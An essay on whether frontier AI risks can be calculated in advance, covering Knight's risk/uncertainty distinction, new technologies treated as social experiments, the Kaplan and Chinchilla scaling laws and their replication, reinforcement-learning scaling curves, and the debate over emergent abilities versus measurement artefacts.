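# Do scaling laws and pre-deployment tests make the risks of frontier AI calculable?

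## What makes the risk of a new technology calculable?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them by training very large neural networks on text, code and images. People use them as chatbots, programming assistants and software agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Before releasing a model, the developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and then decides whether it is safe enough. To make that decision, the developer has to assume that someone can say beforehand what might go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be.

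Researchers disagree about whether anyone can calculate the risks of frontier AI. Some point out that performance in training improves smoothly as developers use more computation, and that tests before release give at least some warning of dangerous abilities. Others regard each release as an experiment on society, because earlier models had abilities that nobody had forecast and many effects on people appear only in use. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "risk" covers, a question economists and philosophers worked on long before there were AI models.

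### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Fire insurance deals with the measurable kind. If an insurer covers 100,000 similar houses in a country where about one such house in a thousand burns down each year, it should expect about 100 fires a year. If the fires are independent, the number will fall between roughly 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20. No owner can tell whether her own house will burn, but the insurer only needs to estimate the total. Knight observed that a business that knows all the possible outcomes and the probability of each can turn its losses into a fixed cost, like rent.

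A risk is calculable in this sense when someone can list the possible outcomes and use evidence to estimate the probability and size of each, with a stated margin of error. *The Idea of Precaution*, a work on the regulation of biotechnology, similarly calls a risk calculable when people know both the damage scenario and its statistical probability.

One can work out the probabilities for dice from their symmetry, but for houses one has to count past cases. Counting requires a group of cases that are alike in the respects that matter, and Knight thought that true uncertainty arises mainly where a situation is so nearly unique that no one can form such a group. In his chapter on knowledge, he made the more general point that people can infer the future from the past only if things of the same kind keep behaving the same way, and that somebody has to decide which things are of the same kind.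 An actuary can treat two brick houses as the same kind of thing, but it is much harder to say whether a new AI model is the same kind of thing as the model before it, so that the older model's record counts as evidence about the new one.

Knight added that a unique event can still be calculable. A gambler who knows the odds can spread his bets over a hundred different games as safely as over a hundred rounds of one game. But he cannot average out a bet on which his whole fortune or his life depends. Even a sound probability for a catastrophe may therefore give little of the reassurance that an insurer gets from knowing the odds.

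John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year and came to a related conclusion by way of logic. For Keynes a probability was a relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion, and he denied that every such relation has a number. Some pairs of them, he thought, do not even allow a ranking. One of his examples is a person setting out for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. The walker knows the possible outcomes, rain or no rain, and has evidence for each, but has no rule for weighing one piece of evidence against the other. This is uncertainty in the narrow sense: known outcomes without well-grounded probabilities. (The walker could still name odds at which she would bet, and some decision theorists hold that such a subjective probability is available for any unknown.)

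Weather forecasters have made rain much more calculable by issuing numerical forecasts and checking them against what happened, day after day for decades. "Uncertain" describes what people know about an event at a given time, so a record of tested predictions can make an uncertain event calculable.

Neither category fits a harm that nobody has thought of. Knight came close to describing such harms when he allowed for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. Later writers call this condition ignorance. According to *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing*, Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, sorts states of knowledge by how much people know about the possible outcomes and how much they know about the likelihood of each. *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics in the Covid-19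 pandemic, uses the same two measures to define ignorance as knowing only some of the possible outcomes and not knowing how likely any of them is.

Household refrigerators are an example. Manufacturers began filling them with chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s because these gases neither burn nor poison people, which made them clearly safer with respect to the hazards engineers had in mind. Engineers could not estimate the probability of damage to the ozone layer because nobody had identified that hazard until the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed it in 1974.

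Ignorance is hard to deal with because a list of outcomes looks equally complete whether or not something is missing. More research does not always help. According to *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing*, Stirling believes new knowledge often undermines what people thought they knew, so a problem can move from apparent risk back to uncertainty or ignorance.

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, distinguishes two reasons why an assessor may be unable to put a number on something. She may have no basis for judging its size, or the question may be too loosely defined to have a numerical answer. "Will this model be dangerous?" is too loosely defined until someone specifies who might be harmed, who would be using the model and over what period.

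### Release as an experiment

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), builds an account of new technology on these distinctions. It calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to readily assess its benefits and risks from that experience. Van de Poel argues that engineers should also learn about a new technology in other ways, such as simulations and laboratory tests, but that these methods leave large uncertainties and unknowns. Many of these shrink only when people start to use the technology in ordinary life (the philosopher Joost Mollen has since argued the same for language models). Unexpected consequences therefore remain likely even after every reasonable effort to foresee them. Introducing the technology is thus an experiment, even if nobody planned it as one, because people find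 out what it does by using it.

A new bridge of a known design is not experimental by this definition, because engineers have built others like it and watched them carry traffic for decades. Van de Poel contrasts it with Google Glass, the spectacles with a built-in camera and display. The lens and battery were well understood, but nobody had lived in a society where any passer-by might be filming, so nobody could predict from experience how people would behave in it.

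Van de Poel admits that the line between the two is not sharp, and *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a textbook chapter, adds that even a new bridge is experimental to some degree. Van de Poel gives nuclear energy as an example that falls in between. After more than fifty years, operators have ample experience of some of its hazards, and in those respects the technology is no longer experimental. However, nuclear waste needs safe storage for up to 10,000 years, and fifty years of experience is very little compared with that. The same power station can thus pose a calculable risk in one respect and be an experiment in another, because how much experience is enough depends on the effect in question.

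The same will hold for AI models. A developer with a year of usage records may know fairly precisely how often its chatbot gets a sum wrong, but have almost no idea how ten years of such chatbots will affect pupils' arithmetic. AI developers also replace their leading models within months, so much of the experience available for forecasting comes from older models and is useful only to the extent that the new models resemble them.

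Waiting for experience has its own drawback, which the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980 and philosophers now call the control dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily but do not know what its social effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is often so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. According to van de Poel, most approaches have tried to solve this dilemma by improving foresight. He doubts that this is enough, partly because some effects will still come as a surprise and partly because foresight tends to focus on thrilling but improbable scenarios, such as the "grey goo" of self-copying nanorobots that consume the planet. He proposes instead to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens, and keep open the option of changing course.

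Not everyone accepts that this counts as an experiment. Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, points out that a scientist normally sets the conditions of an experiment and intervenes from outside the system under study. Many new technologies depend on laws, institutions and human operators as well as on hardware, and nobody stands outside a society that is adapting to them. Van de Poel concedes that his social experiments have no clearly distinguishable, scientifically trained experimenter, and that people learn from them by trial and error. This matters because a laboratory experiment is designed to produce knowledge, whereas a product release with no one assigned to watch for harm may expose just as many people and produce much less knowledge.

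### What depends on the answer

Suppose the operator of a chemical plant knows that the yearly probability of an explosion is one in a million and that an explosion could kill up to 200 people nearby. She can publish both figures, a regulator can compare them with a legal limit, and the neighbours, if consulted, can make a reasonably informed decision about whether to accept the danger. If the explosion is a recognised possibility but its probability is unknown, the regulator can still take precautions. *The Idea of Precaution* examines the thesis that there is a duty to do so even when people know only that the probability is greater than zero. But precaution requires a damage scenario to guard against, so if nobody has identified a harm, the operator cannot disclose it and the regulator cannot set a limit on it.

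Informed consent also fails when a technology's possible effects are unknown. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who had described engineering as social experimentation since the early 1980s, wanted to borrow the rule of informed consent from medicine. Where nobody can identify the affected individuals one by one, they proposed to spread the information a rational person would need and let a representative group consent by proxy. Van de Poel objects that many technological dangers are collective, so a rule of individual consent would let any affected person veto a project, however large its benefits to everyone else. He adds that for an experimental technology, the information a rational person would need may not exist. In medical trials, doctors usually know at least the possible effects of a treatment, even when they are unsure of the probabilities.

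Van de Poel therefore replaces consent with sixteen conditions, whose wording shows what changes when the risks cannot be calculated. Codes for medical research require a favourable balance of risks and benefits. He drops that requirement, because striking a balance takes fairly accurate knowledge of both, and requires only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit. He demands much more of the people running the experiment, who must monitor it, be able and willing to stop it, scale it up in deliberate steps, avoid becoming locked in to the technology, and obtain approval from a democratically legitimate body. His first condition is that they exhaust the other reasonable means of learning about the dangers, including laboratory tests. He and his opponents therefore both call for testing before release, but they disagree about how much is still unknown when the tests are finished.

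Calculating a risk makes it easier to argue about in public, but does not show that the people who bear it ought to accept it. The people who live beside the chemical plant may bear all the danger while the profits go elsewhere, and an estimate of one in a million does not address that complaint. Taebi, Roeser and van de Poel (2012) argue in *The ethics of nuclear power* that risk assessment should be accompanied by an explicit discussion of moral acceptability, including what the present generation may impose on later ones.

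The philosopher Martin Peterson has objected that calling a technology's introduction an "experiment" does not tell people what they want to know, which is whether the technology is morally acceptable. Van de Poel's reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), restates the objection as the claim that the label would replace the question of whether technology X is ethically acceptable with a different one.

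Defenders of the approach intend that replacement. *New Technologies as Social Experiments*, a 4TU.Ethics and Technology research project that ran from 2011 to 2016, traces the stalemate between friends and enemies of new technologies to their shared assumption that society decides once, at the start, whether to let a technology in. That decision requires a verdict on consequences nobody yet knows. But people can begin to judge now whether the introduction is an acceptable experiment, by checking who is monitoring it and whether anyone can stop it, and they can judge it again next year. *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, Oxford University Press's summary of a chapter in Peterson's textbook, grants that the new question might be easier to answer but notes that no institution has formally tried the idea. Peterson was not persuaded, and his *What is the Point of Thinking of New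 Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017) criticises three possible motives for adopting the label.

He is right that calling a technology an "experiment" doesn't by itself settle whether it is acceptable. In van de Poel's framework, acceptability depends on sixteen conditions, and someone could apply most of them without using the word. But the objection is about the moral use of the idea, not about how much anyone can know about a technology's effects before people use it. For AI models, that depends on how developers make and test them.

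### From computing power to effects on society

A frontier model is a neural network, a very long sequence of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters are random when training starts. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the network computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

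The training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for one half, and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. During training, developers track the average loss over a large body of text.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A common estimate for a standard network is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer chooses the amount of compute in advance, so it is the natural starting point for a forecast.

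After this first phase, developers train the network further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. They may also connect it to tools such as a web browser. Engineers do not write the model's abilities into it line by line at any stage. A bridge engineer can calculate the load a beam will bear from the properties of steel, but an AI developer generally has to build the model and then find out what it can do.

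Pre-deployment evaluations test a model's abilities and behaviour before release. Developers and outside specialists ask the model questions with known answers, give it longer tasks in a simulated computer system, and try to provoke it into harmful behaviour. Sometimes they also compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Many developers then check the results against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards.

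Somebody who wanted to calculate the risk of a model before its developer had built it would have to get from the compute budget to the consequences for society, with evidence for each of these steps:

1. From compute to training loss: how well a model of a given size, trained on a given amount of data, will predict text.
2. From training loss to ability: what a lower loss means for a particular job, such as writing a working program or planning a chemical synthesis.
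3. From ability to test results: how much of what the model can do the testers will manage to see.
4. From test results to probable harm: who would use a dangerous ability, against which defences, and with how much damage.
5. From single harms to effects on society: what happens to work, schooling or politics when millions of people use such models every day.

Errors accumulate from step to step. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps multiplies the estimate by a factor that the analyst knows only to within three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the final figure is uncertain by a factor of about twelve in either direction. If they all lean the same way, it can be wrong by a factor of 243. An estimate this uncertain may still be useful to a regulator, provided that the analyst states the uncertainty. But if nobody can list the possible outcomes of a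 step, the analyst has no factor to put in for it, however exact the forecast of the training loss was.

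## How well do scaling laws predict a model's training loss?

Forecasters have the best evidence for the first of the five steps from compute to effects on society. Training loss is a well-defined number that a developer can measure easily. Before paying for a large model, she can also train dozens of small ones in the same way, which gives her the group of similar cases that Knight asked for. She then fits a curve to their losses. This curve, called a scaling law, relates the loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the compute.

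### The power laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. As long as data and training time were plentiful, the loss followed a power law in which each doubling of the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent, whether the model was tiny or large. When the researchers divided the compute budget well between a bigger model and more data, each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent, over a range of eight orders of magnitude. Most other design choices mattered little. The ratio of a network's width to its depth, for example, could vary by a factor of 40 while the loss changed by only a few per cent.

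A quantity that depends on little besides scale is easy to forecast. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules, but said they had no solid theory to derive the formulas from. This matters for extrapolation because a theory would also show where the formulas stop applying. They did find one limit by calculating that their formulas for compute and data contradicted each other at roughly 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one of the formulas had to fail by then. That was far beyond any model in their 2020 study, but developers came close to it within about two years and have since gone well past it.

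The contradiction arose because Kaplan and colleagues thought data should grow slowly. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) revised this advice, based on over 400 models trained at DeepMind. It found that model and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

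They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally reduce it as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, regardless of how much data each was trained on, so a model that they judged partway through had not yet gone through the final small steps. This made short runs look worse than they needed to, and made extra parameters seem more useful than extra data. The measurements were careful and the curve through them was smooth, but it led developers to build models that were too large for their data, because the learning-rate schedule, which nobody had thought important, was not the best one.

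Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a full-sized model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used for Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text rather than 300 billion. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large public collection of books, web pages, code and scientific articles.

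### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula for the final loss L:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five values come from fitting the formula to the runs.

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. After "She opened the", the next word could be "door", "letter" or "meeting", and no amount of training removes that uncertainty. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. The first shrinks as N grows and the second as D grows, at rates determined by the exponents a and b.

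The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, the size penalty comes to 0.083 and the data penalty to 0.163, so

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

The same formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. Its size penalty is only 0.05, but its data penalty is 0.25, which is why a smaller model trained on more data could reach a lower loss with the same compute budget.

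Suppose that a developer has ten times Chinchilla's compute and splits the increase evenly between model size and data, so that the model has about 221 billion parameters and trains on about 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss to about 1.86. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from about 14.4 to 15.5 per cent. The total loss falls only slightly because most of it is the floor E, which no developer can reduce, but the part above the floor falls by 29 per cent.

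### How precise is the forecast?

Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the institute Epoch AI tried to reproduce the formula. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. They fitted the same formula to these points and got different coefficients.

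Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 for publication, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, because they had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also affected the stated margins of error. For the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute, the original paper gave a range from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues, whose own range was about fifty times as wide, calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

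The choice of coefficients changes the worked example as follows.

| Coefficients | Floor E | Loss for Chinchilla | Loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.69 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.92 |

The estimates of Chinchilla's loss differ by up to 0.05. That is under 3 per cent of the total loss, but it is about as much as the loss would fall if a developer used ten times the compute. The gap also widens with further extrapolation. At a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, the published formula gives a loss of 1.78, which is below the 1.82 that the Epoch AI team estimates is the lowest loss any model could reach.

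The replication supported the original paper's practical advice. The corrected coefficients imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, whereas the faulty ones implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and still confirmed its guidance on dividing compute between model size and data. This guidance has therefore held up better than the formula's exact loss predictions.

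A scaling law that fits its data closely can still be much less accurate when extrapolated. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a revised one. The Chinchilla formula fits one collection of runs almost perfectly (R² = 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit), but its errors are about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed a slight bend in their data, so a line through their smallest models gave different predictions from a line through their largest. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), neither the 2020 team nor the 2022 team checked its fitted power laws against larger runs. Training Chinchilla showed that the new allocation beat the old one, but it didn't test a loss prediction made in advance.

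### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses, L = aC^b + c, where C is the compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began and used no partial results from that run. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data so that GPT-4 could not score well by memorising the test. When the run finished, the measured loss was very close to the prediction.

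This extrapolation is the best single piece of evidence that the first step of a risk calculation is feasible. It spanned four orders of magnitude, roughly the ratio between the weight of a large horse and that of a mouse. It also answers the worry that a new model might be a different kind of thing from its predecessors, though only with respect to loss and with the training methods held constant.

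The evidence has limits, though. OpenAI showed the result as a point on a chart without giving a numerical error, and it withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise. This was also a single successful forecast that OpenAI chose to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar forecasts failed.

OpenAI's main reason for the work was economic. A developer cannot afford to run its largest model many times to find good settings, so it has to find them on small ones. OpenAI also gave a safety reason, which was that developers can make better decisions about alignment (making the model behave as intended), safety measures and release if they have a sense of a model's abilities before training it. It planned to register forecasts of various abilities before large training runs and hoped that other developers would do the same. This argument is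 about abilities, but the forecast over a factor of 10,000 was of the loss. The company also predicted GPT-4's score on part of a programming test, and in the same pages it acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

### Training after pre-training

All these formulas describe pre-training, the first phase of training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that extra compute in pre-training still helps, but gains increasingly come from further training and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. These gains are particularly large on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

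Much of the later training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers used little compute for this phase at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on it for its model R1-Zero, 3.75 per cent of the compute for pre-training. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the processors used to train models.) But OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from its model o1 to its successor o3, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4.

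The Chinchilla formula cannot forecast the result of this phase, because the goal is no longer to predict a fixed body of text. Researchers usually track the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve the problem. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so Khatri and colleagues replaced the power law with an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^k)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, and "start" is the pass rate before it. The ceiling is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. With illustrative values of 0.30 for the start, 0.60 for the ceiling, 5,000 GPU-hours for M and 1 for k, the pass rate is 0.45 at 5,000 GPU-hours and 0.57 at 50,000. Another 50,000 GPU-hours add only about 0.01.

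Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta or at universities, tested this curve mainly on mathematics problems, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In their longest run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and compared the rest of the run with the extrapolation. They did the same with Scout, a larger Meta model, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolating to 45,000. Both times, the later results followed the curve closely. Three runs with the same method gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02, so the forecast had a margin of error, which a risk calculation requires.

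This is progress in a field that Khatri and colleagues had described as "more art than science", but the GPT-4 forecast was much more ambitious. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of two or three from the early part of the same run, whereas OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of 10,000 from other, smaller models. As the illustration shows, a forecast over the flat part of an S-curve may also be easy to get right, because the curve barely rises there.

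The forecast also depends on the training method. Some of the methods that Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and others did better than their rivals with little compute but worse with a lot. In an early version of their method, using a more precise number format in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, more than four times the margin of error. In the final version, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. A regulator using such a curve would therefore need to know the developer's exact method and refit the curve when the method changed.

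Researchers have not settled on the shape of the curve either. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that a power law described test loss on mathematics problems well across 63 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. This need not contradict the S-curve, since the two studies tracked different scores, but curves that agree over the measured range can diverge beyond it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give theoretical grounds for both an S-shaped and a straight-line relation to the logarithm of compute, each as an approximation over a limited range. They also found that how reliably early results predicted later ones varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

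Developers want a model that is good at more than the problems it trained on. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from the training set, so the test problems closely resembled the training problems. They saw similar trends on a separate mathematics competition, but when they trained on small batches of problems, scores on outside tests stalled while the held-back score was still rising. The divergence was sharper when Cheng and colleagues trained two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse, so even a perfect forecast of their mathematics scores would have been very little help in predicting the rest.

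Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind achieved a longer extrapolation in a simpler setting. They trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and fitted laws that held when they increased compute by up to a hundred times. This worked only after they changed the score. The average reward rose unevenly and did not extrapolate, because game designers award points in ways that do not track learning step by step. The team instead compared agents pairwise on the same game levels and gave each an Elo rating, as used in chess, which rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Elo ratings were more predictable than rewards but are less informative, because they show which of two agents usually wins but not what either can do. In Craftax, the best model size also shrank briefly as compute grew, and the team argues that scaling laws will not exist for every environment.

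A training forecast also leaves out the compute used to run the model after training. Customers can decide how long the model works on each problem, how many attempts it makes and which attempts to keep. The developer can measure how results improve with more compute, but does not control how much compute others will pay for once the model is on their own computers.

### What the average leaves out

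Pre-training loss is therefore close to calculable in the strict sense. Researchers forecast one outcome from measured cases, and they can check the margin of error and correct it when it is wrong. Reinforcement learning results can be forecast in a similar way over shorter extrapolations, when the method is fixed and the kind of problem is familiar.

But developers average the loss over text that mostly has nothing to do with danger. Suppose that one token in a thousand comes from advanced chemistry, and that a new model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. Its typical probability for the correct next token in a chemistry text rises from 5 to 37 per cent. Yet this lowers the overall loss by only 0.002, a small fraction of the difference between the losses predicted by the published Chinchilla coefficients and the corrected ones. Developers can measure the loss on chemistry separately,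 but only if they think to test it.

A regulator also cannot set a general limit on loss, such as 1.9, because the numbers depend on the test text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that smooth improvement in the loss may hide qualitative changes in ability. They compared it to economic growth, where steady aggregate figures don't show which inventions produced them. A developer with an exact forecast of the loss on the chemistry texts alone would still not know whether the model could guide somebody through making a nerve agent, or whether anybody would ask it to.

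## Are sudden new abilities real, or an effect of how they are measured?

The second step of a risk calculation, predicting ability from training loss, is harder than the first. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can predict a large language model's overall loss, but not which specific abilities it will have. Their main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in a range of sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added two three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8 per cent of the time, and the one with 175 billion 80 per cent of the time. A tester who had seen only the small versions would have had little reason to expect the larger ones to do much better.

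Scores also rose sharply with model size on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25 per cent. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent. A smooth average can hide such changes because any one task is a tiny part of it. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. They warned that a dangerous ability could appear just as suddenly, in which case tests on smaller models might not reveal it.

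In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. This does not quite follow, because a small model may lack an ability and still show signs that larger models will have it. Much of the later debate is about whether such signs exist and whether anyone could have recognised them before the ability appeared.

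In one example, experts misjudged why a model's scores did not improve with size. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suggested that the network's design or its training goal might be to blame, and proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3. The 540-billion-parameter version, trained with about eight times as much compute as the largest GPT-3, scored above chance. More scale was enough, although the results from smaller models had given no sign of this.

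The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data and changes to the network might explain this. A regulator therefore cannot treat the size at which an ability first appeared as a safe limit for later models.

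### How a smooth improvement can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose the loss per token on a task, −ln p, falls smoothly as models grow. Then p, the probability that the model gets a token right, rises smoothly too. But testers often give credit only when the whole answer is right. If the answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p^L.

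For an answer of ten tokens, this works out as follows.

| Probability that each token is right | Probability that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score for complete answers rises by only 11 percentage points. A smaller improvement in p, from 0.8 to 0.99, raises the score by about 80 points. The average number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls in proportion to the rise in p, so a plot of that number would show no sudden ability.

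Small tests make the effect worse. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and will then look the same as a model that has learned nothing.

The formula also makes the GPT-3 figures less abrupt. If we treat each sum as three independent digits, getting 80 per cent of sums right implies getting about 93 per cent of digits right, and 8 per cent implies about 43 per cent. A score of "less than 1 per cent" is consistent with any digit accuracy up to about 22 per cent, and random guessing would get 10 per cent. The smaller versions may therefore have doubled their accuracy per digit while their published score stayed below 1 per cent.

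Scores can also jump when the answer is a single token. A multiple-choice test usually gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and none otherwise. If that probability rises from 30 to 34 per cent while a rival option stays at 32, the model's answer goes from wrong to right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general argument that gradual progress can look sudden when a test turns a continuous score into a pass or a fail.

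### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and his co-authors first tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, from exact matches to the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer. The sudden jump became a steady improvement. When they went back to exact matches but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer, roughly in line with p^L. However, they had only four sizes of model, which is too few to distinguish well between a smooth curve and one with a bend.

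Their second test used BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. If sudden abilities were a property of the models, they should appear under any reasonable scoring method. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 scoring methods showed possible emergence. More than 92 per cent of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two methods, exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice rule. When the team rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers using the probabilities the model had assigned to the options, its sudden gains disappeared.

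The 92 per cent figure needs some care, because it would be high anyway if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two scores. The LaMDA comparison is stronger evidence, since it changed only the score and kept the same model and tasks. A list of jumps is also unreliable because researchers can inspect tens of thousands of curves, given over 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 families of models, and some will jump by chance.

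In the third test, the team deliberately made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability all at once.

This shows that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced every recorded jump. Schaeffer and colleagues stated that they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models. They also acknowledged that errors on successive tokens are not independent, but defended p^L as an approximation that reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

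### Thresholds in the loss

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they noted that they could not use this to predict the size at which scores would start to rise. A developer who sees the loss falling can therefore tell that models are improving at the task, but not when they will improve enough to matter.

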